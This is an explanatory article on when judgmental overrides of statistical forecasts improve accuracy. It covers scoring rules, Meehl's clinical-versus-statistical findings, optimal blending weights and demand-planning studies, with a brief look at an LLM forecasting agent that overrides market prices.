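# When judgmental overrides of statistical forecasts help, and what that implies for AI forecasters

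## What is a judgmental override, and how is it scored?

A judgmental override is a change that someone makes to an existing forecast based on their own judgment. For example, a planner at a food company sees that the software forecasts sales of 600 cases next month, knows that a supermarket is about to run a promotion, and enters 650 instead. The 600 is the base forecast and the 650 is the final forecast. Business forecasters make overrides every working day, and programs built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) now make them too. In both cases, an override helps if the final forecast is closer to the outcome than the base forecast.

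The main sources of base forecasts are statistical models, base rates and crowd forecasts. A statistical model turns past data into a prediction. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) studied four supply-chain companies whose software relied on simple methods such as exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past sales in which recent periods count most. A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. If governments have lost 12 of the last 40 comparable votes, the base rate for a defeat is 30%. A crowd forecast combines the probabilities of many forecasters. The price on a prediction market is one example. If traders pay 30 cents for a contract that returns a dollar when an event happens, they jointly put its probability at about 30%.

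An LLM forecasting agent is a large language model that searches for evidence, reasons about it and returns a probability or a number. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one. At each step the model writes down its current probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It then chooses an action, such as searching the web or reading a page, and the result becomes part of its input for the next step. After at most ten steps it submits a final probability.

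One of Murphy's test questions was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one run, the agent started at 50% and fell to 5% after its first search because it estimated that fewer than 1% of renaming attempts succeed. It rose to 65% after finding the executive order and learning that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches were inconclusive. When it submitted its forecast, it dropped to 28%, reasoning that the site used static map images and that such sites take years to update. The site did not make the change in time. Four other runs did not consider the static maps, and the average of all five was 57%.

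When a question also trades on a market, Murphy includes the market price in the agent's instructions. ForecastBench, the public benchmark that supplied his main test questions, calls this price the freeze value. The agent can defer to the price, blend it with its own estimate by averaging the two, or override it with its own estimate. A blend also moves the forecast away from the market price, so it is scored the same way as an override.

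An override has a direction, up or down, and a size. For quantities, Fildes and colleagues measure size relative to the base forecast:

size = 100 × (final forecast − base forecast) / base forecast

Raising a forecast from 600 to 650 is an upward override of 8.3%. Doubling a forecast counts as a 100% change but halving it counts as only 50%, so Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, take the logarithm of the ratio of final to base forecast, which gives doubling and halving the same size with opposite signs. Overrides of probabilities are usually measured in percentage points, so moving from 30% to 50% is an upward override of 20 points.

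### Why the forecaster's own accuracy is the wrong test

Some things are much easier to forecast than others, whoever does the forecasting. INFORMS's *Business forecasting effectiveness* (2011) illustrates this with forecasts of the percentage of heads in 10, 100 and 1,000 coin tosses. The only sensible forecast is 50% every time, and no skill or software can improve on it. Yet the average error is about 12 percentage points for 10 tosses and a little over one point for 1,000. Ranking forecasters by accuracy alone would therefore favor whoever was assigned the 1,000 tosses.

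Scoring an override means comparing the accuracy of the forecast before and after the change, on the same case. Business forecasters call the adjusted forecast's accuracy minus the base forecast's accuracy "forecast value added". Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines it for any step in a forecasting process, including the move from a naive forecast (repeat the last period's figure) to a statistical one. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, use it for judgmental changes to a model's output, which is the sense that matters for overrides.

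The calculation requires the base forecast, the final forecast and the actual outcome for every case. In Gilliland's illustration, the naive forecast has an average error of 50%, the statistical forecast 40% and the final forecast 42%. The software therefore reduces the error by ten percentage points, and the managers' overrides raise it by two. Someone who compared only the final forecast with the naive one would see an eight-point improvement and might credit the managers for it. IBF (2014), a trade body for business forecasters, points out that some systems keep only the latest adjusted forecast and discard the one it replaced, so many companies cannot do this calculation.

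### Scoring a quantity

The commonest measure in business is the absolute percentage error:

percentage error = 100 × |forecast − actual| / actual

Suppose the model forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and sales turn out to be 580. The numbers come from Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*. The model missed by 20 units, an error of 3.4%. The planner missed by 70, an error of 12.1%. The forecast value added is 3.4 − 12.1, or about −8.6 percentage points. (With errors, where lower is better, one subtracts the new error from the old.)

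Fildes and Goodwin call this a wrong-sided adjustment, because the planner raised the forecast and sales came in below 600. A wrong-sided adjustment always makes the forecast worse, but an adjustment in the right direction can too, if it goes too far. Had sales been 620, the planner would have been right to expect more than 600, but the adjusted forecast would have been off by 30 units and the model's by only 20. Raising the forecast from 600 to 650 improves it only if sales exceed 625, the midpoint between the two.

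Averaging percentage errors over many products is also misleading, because a few slow months can dominate the average. A miss of 50 units is an error of 10% when sales are 500 and of 100% when sales are 50. This affects upward overrides most, because they add the most error when sales turn out low, which is also when dividing by sales inflates the error. Davydenko and Fildes propose instead dividing the average absolute error of the adjusted forecasts by that of the statistical forecasts for each product. They combine these ratios across products with a geometric mean, so that halving the error on one product and doubling it on another cancel out. A result below 1 means that the overrides helped.

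Whether overrides appear to help or harm can depend on the error measure. Davydenko and Fildes applied both measures to 4,779 adjusted forecasts at a European maker of household and personal care products. The overrides raised the mean percentage error from 48% to 57%, but reduced error by about 10% on the relative measure. If a company's losses rise in proportion to its forecast error in units, the relative measure is the better guide, and reports of harmful overrides that rest on mean percentage error alone deserve some suspicion.

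Scoring an override against the statistical forecast also makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity. Fildes and Goodwin found a retailer whose planners often gave as their "forecast" the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, instead of expected sales. Their upward changes raised the mean percentage error from 32% to 65%, so they appeared to be making the computer's forecasts much worse.

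### Scoring a probability

For events that either happen or do not, the standard measure is the Brier score. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the result:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score for a set of questions is the average of the scores on the individual questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference. It equals one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's. When the reference is the base forecast, a skill score above zero means the override helped.

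Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, and ForecastBench now uses it as its main measure. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly, though it is easy to misread that way. A forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't scores 51, despite being on the right side of 50% every time.

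In this example, a market is at 30% and an agent overrides it to 50%. The table shows the scores for a single question, and then for 100 such questions when 45 or 35 of the events happen.

| Outcome | Market's Brier score | Agent's Brier score | Value added | Skill score | Market's Brier Index | Agent's Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.49 | 0.25 | +0.24 | +0.49 | 30 | 50 |
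| Event does not happen | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 | −1.78 | 70 | 50 |
| 45 of 100 happen | 0.27 | 0.25 | +0.02 | +0.07 | 48 | 50 |
| 35 of 100 happen | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 52 | 50 |

The agent gains more when the event happens (0.24) than it loses when it does not (0.16), so it breaks even when events of this kind happen 40% of the time. That is again the midpoint between the two forecasts. In general, an override improves the expected Brier score when the true probability is closer to the new forecast than to the old one.

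The Brier Index loses this property on a single question. Moving from 30% to 50% gains the agent 20 points if the event happens and loses 20 if it doesn't, so the break-even probability becomes 50%. If the true chance were 45%, the agent would expect a better score by staying at 30%, although 50% is much nearer the truth. Kučinskas and colleagues at first overlooked this and corrected it after two readers objected. The practical solution, which ForecastBench uses, is to average the Brier scores over all questions before converting to the index. With as few as ten independent questions, honest reporting is then very close to the best strategy.

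### People choose which forecasts to change

Comparing the forecasts planners changed with the ones they left alone is not a fair test of overrides, because the two groups differ before planners change anything. Planners do not choose at random. They may pick the products that look hardest to forecast, or those they know something about. In the extreme case, they know of a broken-leg cue, a rare and reliable fact, absent from the model, that makes its forecast inapplicable.

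The data in Fildes and colleagues from 2006 show how badly this can mislead, and in both directions. At the retailer, the computer's own mean percentage error was 19% on the forecasts that planners left alone and 41% on those they lowered. After lowering, the error was 28%. Set against the untouched 19%, the planners look incompetent; set against the 41% they started from, they did well. At the three manufacturers the trap runs the other way. Forecasts that planners raised ended with an error of 40%, far better than the 60% on those they left alone. But the computer's error on the raised forecasts had been only 29%. (The median error on the same forecasts fell slightly, from 20% to 18%, so here too the verdict depends on the measure.)

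Scoring each override against the forecast it replaced removes this problem for the cases people chose to change, but it doesn't show how they would have done on the cases they left alone. Unlike most people who overrule a machine, forecasters can score both forecasts once the outcome is known. A judge who detains a defendant against an algorithm's advice never learns whether that person would have returned to court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, had to use special statistical methods to get around this, and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

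Price overrides raise the same difficulty, since a shop cannot observe what it would have sold at a different price. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where managers can overrule the pricing algorithm. In one trial, covering 32,000 products, they blocked a random share of the overrides that the company's own measure predicted would do badly, and profits rose. In a larger trial, covering 650,000 products, they blocked overrides regardless of quality. Revenue fell, and profit did not change significantly. An average over all overrides can therefore hide the difference between useful and harmful ones. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), managers' overrides at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability overall but beat the software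 on products whose sales were still growing.

### One outcome proves very little

Suppose the market stood at 30%, the agent forecast 50%, and the event happened. The agent gets the better score, but the market may still have been exactly right, because events with a true probability of 30% happen three times in ten.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many years of presidential elections it would take to show that one forecaster is better than another. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone tossing a coin. Distinguishing a forecaster who correctly says 89% from a rival who says 85% takes 2,588 years. Both figures rest on the optimistic assumption that elections are independent of one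 another.

Counting the states separately helps less than one would hope, because polling errors tend to run the same way across the country. If N states each vote in T elections, and the correlation between forecasting errors in any two states is ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance for a single state. More states shrink the first term and leave the second untouched. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty states in one election carry about as much information as two independent contests.

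Forecasting agents answer many more questions than that, but the gains are also small. In the example where 45% of events happen, the override gains 0.02 per question on average, but on any single question it either gains 0.24 or loses 0.16. The expected gain reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 400 independent questions. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes the effect of chance differences in question difficulty, which Murphy estimates account for 62% of the variation in scores. Related questions are still not independent, however, so a hundred overrides on the course of one war may amount to only a few independent tests.

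## When should judgment beat a model in theory?

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them, and everyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. Meehl gathered about 20 studies that had tried both on the same task, such as predicting college grades or success on parole. In every one the formula did as well as the experts or better, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. (Meehl had scored one study as a win for the experts, but a statistical error had inflated its result.)

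The experts often had more information than the formula used. In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted the grades of incoming students. The formula used an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counselors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

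William Grove later led a much larger search, which he and four colleagues published in full in 2000. They found 136 studies comparing formulas with experts on health and human behavior, and counted a difference in accuracy only if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were about even in 64. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little difference to how well experts did. In most of the studies the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts. Grove and Meehl therefore attributed the eight exceptions to chance and the experts' extra information.

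This is strong evidence against replacing a good formula with an expert's opinion, but weaker evidence against adjusting the formula's output, because the studies mostly compared complete predictions. Judgment could still help in the 64 ties, since averaging two equally accurate forecasts that make different mistakes produces a better one.

### Why simple formulas do so well

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) explains that experts usually know which facts matter and in which direction, but combine them badly. Meehl's *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* also describes the mind as a poor tool for this. Suppose one applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most people don't know how widely test scores and grades vary among applicants or how well each predicts success, so they have little basis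 for weighing one against the other.

A study of Hodgkin's disease separates doctors' skill at observing features from their skill at combining them. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival once a statistical model combined them.

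Dawes and Bernard Corrigan then tested how much the exact weights in a formula matter. They built some formulas that gave each fact a random weight in the right direction, and others that weighted all the facts equally. They also built a "model of the judges", a formula fitted to the judges' predictions instead of to the outcomes. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

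| What was predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

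The model of the judges beat the judges themselves in every row because it applied their approach consistently from case to case. But random weights did about as well, so the judges' particular weights added little accuracy. Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights only for the psychiatric diagnoses, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. The predictions of students' grades used 10 variables and only 90 people, or 9 people per variable, well short of the 15 or 20 that Dawes thought fitted weights needed.

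Dawes found little sign that the averages hid a few outstanding judges. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists who made the psychiatric diagnoses beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted formula. A more important limitation for overrides is that a correlation ignores constant errors, so a planner who always forecasts 100 units too many can still score a perfect 1. These results therefore show that formulas are better at ranking cases, which is not quite the same as getting the level right.

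Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, summarize the literature as a "Golden Rule": given the same evidence, a statistical rule predicts at least as reliably as human experts. The case for overrides therefore begins with experts who have evidence the statistical rule lacks.

### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes override a formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but his doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, because hardly anyone in the data had one, so any sensible person would lower the 90% estimate.

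Meehl nevertheless thought such cases were rare in his own field. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost always keeps people at home, and the prediction doesn't depend on any psychological theory being right. A therapist's impression that a patient is hiding his anger has none of these advantages. Another therapist might not share it, and it is only weakly related to what the patient does next.

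Rare exceptions create a further problem, because even a fairly careful forecaster can raise more false alarms than there are real exceptions. Suppose the formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going out on each of 1,000 evenings, and he has a broken leg on 20 of them. A forecaster spots all 20, but also sees a reason to expect him to stay home on 5% of the other 980 evenings, which is 49 false alarms. On all 69 evenings the forecaster overrides the 90% to 0%. Each override improves the Brier score by 0.81 if the professor has a broken leg, and worsens it by 0.81 on average, from 0.09 to 0.90, if it is a false alarm. With 49 false alarms and only 20 broken legs, the overrides do more harm than good.

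The forecaster's suspicions were still useful. On those 69 evenings, the true chance that the professor went out was about 64%, not the formula's 90%, so lowering the forecast to 64% would have improved the score. The forecaster's mistake was to treat a cue that was right 29% of the time as certain.

### How big should a change be?

The same reasoning applies to quantities. Call the change that the base forecast needed g, and the change that the forecaster made d. If the model forecasts 600 units and sales are 640, then g is 40. The squared error is g² before the override and (g − d)² after it, so the gain is

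g² − (g − d)² = d(2g − d)

The gain is positive only if d has the same sign as g and is less than twice as large, which is another form of the midpoint rule. If the forecast is raised from 600 to 650 (d = 50) and sales are 640 (g = 40), the gain is 50 × (80 − 50) = 1,500. The largest possible gain is g², which occurs when d equals g.

A forecaster doesn't know g in advance, but the expected gain from a given change depends only on g's expected value. If the forecaster knows nothing that helps predict which way the model will miss, that expected value is zero, and a change of size d adds d² to the squared error on average. Changing a forecast on an unfounded hunch therefore makes it less accurate on average, and doubling the change quadruples the added error.

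An override that is right about the direction on average can still do harm if it is too large. Suppose that when a planner raises forecasts by 50 units, the change actually needed averages 15. The planner has useful information, but on average each override increases squared error by 50 × (50 − 30), or 1,000, while raising the forecast by only 15 would reduce it by 225. A company that keeps both the statistical and the adjusted forecasts can estimate the ratio of the change needed to the change made, and shrink future changes accordingly. A full-sized override helps when the needed change averages more than half of the change made. Large changes by demand planners have tended to meet this condition more often than small ones.

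### How much weight does judgment deserve?

Shrinking an override is the same as blending. If the model forecasts 600 and the judge forecasts 650, giving the judge a weight of 0.3 produces 615. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to choose such weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Suppose that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. Let s_m and s_j be the standard deviations of the model's and the judge's errors, and r the correlation between those errors. If judgment gets weight w, the variance of the blend's error is

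(1 − w)²·s_m² + w²·s_j² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_j

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s_m² − r·s_m·s_j) / (s_m² + s_j² − 2r·s_m·s_j)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. The numerator shrinks as the judge's errors become more like the model's, because a judge who makes the same mistakes cannot correct them.

Suppose the model's errors have a spread of 10 units, the judge's have a spread of 15, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The judge's weight is then w = (100 − 45) / (100 + 225 − 90), or about 0.23, and the blend's errors have a spread of about 9.3. A judge who is considerably worse than the model can still improve the forecast slightly. With a correlation of 0.8, the weight would be about −0.24, which would mean moving the forecast away from the judge's view. In an ordinary average, where weights cannot be negative,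 the judge gets zero weight whenever the correlation is at least s_m/s_j, which is two-thirds here.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on judgment | Error spread at that weight | Error spread of an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10.0 | 11.9 |

Against the model's own spread of 10, an equal mix helps only in the first row.

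The weight does not have to be exact. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, any weight between 0.13 and 0.33 keeps the spread below 9.5. In general, if the best weight is w and the forecaster uses v instead, the blend's average gain over the model is v(2w − v) times the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The blend therefore beats the model if judgment gets less than twice its best weight, which is the earlier gain condition.

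It also gives a rule for someone who can only defer to the base forecast, average it equally with judgment, or override it. Averaging beats deferring when the best weight on judgment is above one-quarter. Overriding beats deferring when that weight is above one-half, but beats averaging only when it is above three-quarters. The same thresholds apply when the base forecast is a market price and the judge is a language model, provided that forecasts are scored by squared error, as with the Brier score.

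In practice, judges are often biased. Cox and Summers, in *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, found that experienced store buyers made too little allowance for luck. When a product sells unusually well, it is usually partly by chance, so its later sales tend to fall back toward the average. The buyers predicted too small a drop, and a simple statistical model beat them.

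Blending limits the damage from a bias like this. If the judge in the example also forecasts 10 units too high on average, giving the judge a weight of 0.23 adds only 2.3 units of bias to the blend, and the typical error is still about 9.6. An equal mix adds 5 units, and the typical error rises to 11.3. This partly explains why averaging works for product sales when the experts' forecasts are known to be biased, a puzzle posed in *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts*.

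### Fifty percent model, fifty percent manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested the case for blending. They used five business forecasting situations, each with a manager's forecast and a simple model built from a company database. They isolated the manager's intuition, meaning the part of the forecast that the model's inputs could not explain, and checked whether it helped predict the outcome.

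In all five situations Blattberg and Hoch studied, a combination of model and manager beat either one alone. On cases not used to fit the combination, its R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was on average 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two inputs, an improvement of 16%. They also assessed an equal mix as a rule of thumb, and their subtitle, *50% Model + 50% Manager*, has become the slogan for this approach.

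The evidence covers only five situations, and the models were simple, which left managers plenty to add. *Managerial Judgment and Forecast Combination* also points out that the managers only supplied forecasts, which a statistical procedure then combined with the others. The result supports using managers' opinions as an input, but it does not show that managers who see a model's forecast will adjust it by the right amount.

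Evidence from economics comes closer to testing that. *Man vs. Model* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared macroeconomic models' forecasts before and after forecasters adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with significant exceptions.

### Rare exceptions or routine averaging?

Meehl would have people follow the formula except when they know a decisive fact it leaves out, such as a broken leg. Blattberg and Hoch would give the manager's judgment some weight in every forecast. Grove and Meehl scorned experts who claimed to "use both" methods, pointing out that when a formula favors admitting a student to dental school and the committee disagrees, the school cannot follow both. That is a good reply about admissions, but it doesn't apply to numerical forecasts, because a forecaster torn between 600 and 650 can enter 615.

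The two positions rest on different assumptions about what the judge knows. Meehl's rule works best when the expert looks at much the same facts as a good formula but combines them less consistently. The expert's errors are then larger than the formula's and correlated with them, so the best weight on judgment is close to zero in ordinary cases. The rule also requires exceptions to be easy to recognize, as a broken leg is. Routine averaging works best when the judge knows many small things that the model lacks, none of them decisive. A fashion buyer may have a fair sense of which dresses will sell but know no single fact that invalidates the sales model, so Meehl's rule would leave the buyer's knowledge unused.

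The weighting formula covers both cases. In a broken-leg case, the model's error is likely to be much larger than usual. If its spread rises from 10 to 100 while the judge's stays at 15, and their errors are independent, the best weight on judgment rises to 0.98. A simple average would then be a poor compromise, because the midpoint between the model's 90% and the judge's 0% is 45%, which is still far too high for a man with a broken leg. The sensible policy is to give judgment a modest weight most of the time and override the model almost completely on rare occasions, but its success depends on how well the forecaster can recognize those occasions.

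The weight a judge's forecast should get also depends on how the judge made it. A judge who forecasts 650 from scratch has made a separate estimate, which may deserve a weight of 0.3. A judge who starts from the model's 600 and adds 50 for a promotion missing from the model has estimated only the effect of the promotion. If such estimates are right on average, the full 50 should be added, and averaging the two forecasts equally would wrongly halve it.

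*Understanding and attenuating decision bias in the use of model advice* calls this second approach "divide and conquer." The forecaster relies on the model for everything it has already used and focuses only on what it left out. In the paper's first experiment, people also gave their own weight to facts the model had already taken into account, which made their forecasts worse.

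## Did demand planners improve the computer's forecasts?

Demand planning is a good source of evidence on overrides because some companies keep the software's forecast, the planner's revision and the eventual sales for thousands of products. The best-known study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers more than 60,000 such forecasts from four British-based companies: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. The planners' changes improved accuracy on average at the three manufacturers but reduced it at the retailer.

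The process was similar at every company. Software projected each product's past sales one month ahead, or one week ahead at the retailer. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to compare the result with promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock levels and anything else they knew. The drug company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

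Fildes and Goodwin report that planners changed 75% of forecasts on average, which describes the manufacturers better than the retailer. The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week and changed only about 8% of them. The retailer supplied most of the data, so the share of all 66,068 forecasts that planners changed is just 19% in the 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues.

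Outside the retailer, the planners' changes reduced the mean percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. That improvement is modest given how many meetings went into it, and it combines large gains on some forecasts with large losses on others.

### Lowering forecasts worked better than raising them

The working paper gives errors before and after the planners' changes, according to whether they raised or lowered the forecast.

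| Forecasts | Number | Mean error, software | Mean error, planners | Median error, software | Median error, planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 41% | 28% | 25% | 21% |

The manufacturers' planners were quite good at spotting which forecasts to raise. The software's forecasts for those products were typically about 10% too low, but after the planners raised them, they were typically about 9% too high. The increases were almost twice as large as they should have been, and an override stops helping when it reaches twice the right size. The planners judged the size of their cuts much better. The forecasts they lowered were typically 14% too high before the change and only 2% too low after it.

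Wrong-sided changes, which moved the forecast away from actual sales, harmed accuracy the most. A wrong-sided increase added 44 percentage points to the error on average, compared with 8 points for an increase that overshot. Of the manufacturers' upward changes, 34% were wrong-sided, 32% were in the right direction but overshot, and 34% stopped short of actual sales. Changes that stop short always improve the forecast. Of the downward changes, 47% stopped short and only 28% were wrong-sided. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that avoiding half of the wrong-sided increases would have improved accuracy by 7 points.

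Fildes and colleagues blame wrong-sided increases on optimism rather than bad timing. If a promotion lifted sales a month later than planners expected, the first month's increase would look wrong-sided but the next month's would look right. But when planners raised a forecast in the month after a wrong-sided change, the increase was wrong-sided again 43% of the time.

If the manufacturers had banned upward changes, the average improvement in mean percentage error would have been about 9 points instead of 3.6. In the working paper's data, planners improved the error by about 20 points on the forecasts they lowered and worsened it by about 10 on the ones they raised, which averages out to the 3.6-point improvement over all 7,405 changes. Under a ban, the raised forecasts would have gone back to the software's figures, giving the 9-point average over the same 7,405 forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin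 say the planners' remaining changes would have improved the error by over 20 points, but that figure covers only the lowered forecasts.

### What was the retailer forecasting?

At the retailer, 83% of upward changes were too large or in the wrong direction, and they doubled the mean error. But the planners often entered the stock they wanted to hold instead of the sales they expected, such as 550 units when the software forecast sales of 500.

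The data fit this explanation fairly well. In the typical case, the forecasts that the retailer's planners raised had been neither too high nor too low. Adding a safety margin to such forecasts should move them in the wrong direction about half the time, and 51% of the increases did so. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the planners could predict sales.

But the retailer ran the process badly. Everyone there called the adjusted figures "forecasts", so other managers could easily have taken them for expected sales. The planners had never worked out what risk of running out was worth accepting, or checked whether the margins they added left the shops with too much stock or too little. They also included their adjustments for promotions in the same number, which makes it impossible to tell afterward how good their judgment was on either the margins or the promotions.

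The retailer's software was poor too. On the forecasts that planners lowered, the software had a mean error of 40.9%. The planners reduced this to 28.5%, but a naive forecast that repeated last week's sales had a mean error of 24.5%. Forecast value added depends on the quality of the base forecast as well as the judgment, so a large gain can simply mean that the software was bad.

### The choice of error measure can reverse the verdict

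In the table above, the manufacturers' upward changes look harmful by the mean error and slightly helpful by the median. Davydenko and Fildes studied one of these manufacturers, a maker of household products, over a longer period. Their data show how this disagreement between the mean and the median differs for upward and downward changes. The table below gives the software's error first, then the planners' error. In the last row, the software's average error is set to 1.

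| Measure | Raised (3,394) | Lowered (1,385) | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean percentage error | 39% → 62% | 70% → 45% | 48% → 57% |
| The same, without the most extreme 2% | 31% → 41% | 49% → 30% | 35% → 37% |
| Median percentage error | 25% → 21% | 24% → 17% | 25% → 20% |
| Average relative error | 1 → 0.96 | 1 → 0.71 | 1 → 0.90 |

The mean percentage error favors low forecasts because a miss of a given size is a larger percentage of sales when sales are low. Suppose a product's monthly sales are equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 units. The forecast with the smallest average miss is 30, but a forecast of 22 has a smaller mean percentage error. A planner who correctly raised the forecast from 22 to 30 would appear, by that measure, to have made it worse.

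The median partly avoids this distortion, but it ignores how bad the worst errors are, so planners who improve most forecasts slightly and make a few much worse will look good. By the relative measure, upward changes helped, but only by 4%. A simple count gives a similar result, with 53% of upward changes and 66% of downward changes bringing the forecast closer to actual sales.

On all four measures, planners did better when they lowered forecasts than when they raised them. Upward changes appear harmful only when error is measured by the mean percentage error, and most of the case for banning them depends on that measure. At this manufacturer, a ban would have given up a small improvement. But if large misses are disproportionately costly to a company, it would need a measure that penalizes them more heavily than the relative measure does.

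### Managers who did worse than the model

The managers' forecasts at Organon, a Dutch drug company, look poor whichever measure is used. Its head office produced monthly sales forecasts with a statistical package and sent them to one or two managers in each country, who could change them freely. Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, compared the two sets of forecasts for seven product categories in 37 countries, from one to twelve months ahead. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product line.) The managers' figures differed from the model's about 95% of the time.

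The managers were less accurate than the model at all twelve horizons. At one month, their mean percentage error was 7.6% (not percentage points) higher than the model's in the median combination of country and product category. At twelve months, it was only 1% higher. By squared error, which doesn't favor low forecasts as percentage error does, the managers were still about 2% worse at one month. Their average results were far worse than their median results because a few of their forecasts were terrible.

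Yet in about half of the combinations, the managers' input helped to explain sales in a way that the model's forecast could not. Franses and Legerstee also tested a simple average of each manager's forecast and the model's. On the median squared-error measure at one month, the managers' forecasts alone were 2% worse than the model's, while the averaged forecasts were 7% better. On the percentage measure, the averaged forecasts were 3% better at one month and 7% better at twelve. These figures imply that the best weight on the managers was typically a little under one half, which is high enough for averaging to beat the model but slightly too low for a full override to do so.

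One likely reason these managers did worse than the British manufacturers' planners is that they had a better model to beat. *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) reports that Organon's program re-estimated a range of models every month and selected one based on its recent performance. The British companies' software used simple methods that nobody had tuned to the data, which left more mistakes for people to correct.

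Many of Organon's managers may not have been adjusting the model's forecast. In a survey, only 20 of 42 said they used it as an input to their own. The other 22 were in effect replacing it with a separate forecast, and they reported departing further from the model and tending to forecast higher. The records do not show which managers took which approach, so the results mix overrides of the model with forecasts that ignored it.

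### Promotions

Promotions ought to be an easy case for judgment, because the planner knows when one is coming and software that uses only past sales lacks that information. Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*. They used 18,096 weekly forecasts for 169 household products, and 8% of the forecasts were for weeks with a promotion.

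In promotion weeks, the planners' changes raised the mean percentage error from 59% to 97% and the median from 47% to 50%. The planners were right that the software would underestimate sales, typically by 30%, but their own forecasts were typically 16% too high. On the data that Trapero and colleagues held out for testing, the planners' average error in promotion weeks was 14% higher than the software's.

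Most of the damage came from a few very large increases. Most increases were less than about three times the standard deviation of the product's weekly sales, and these tended to improve the forecast. Larger increases tended to make it less accurate than the software's. A ban on adjusting for promotions would therefore have prevented many useful changes along with the few very harmful ones.

A slightly better model also improved the forecasts without the planners' help. Trapero and colleagues took a standard smoothing method, added whether a promotion was running that week, and had the model learn the effect from earlier promotions. In promotion weeks, its average error was 7% lower than that of the company's software. The company could therefore have given the computer much of what the planners knew. Promotions differ from Meehl's broken leg because they happen repeatedly and leave a record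 of their effect on sales.

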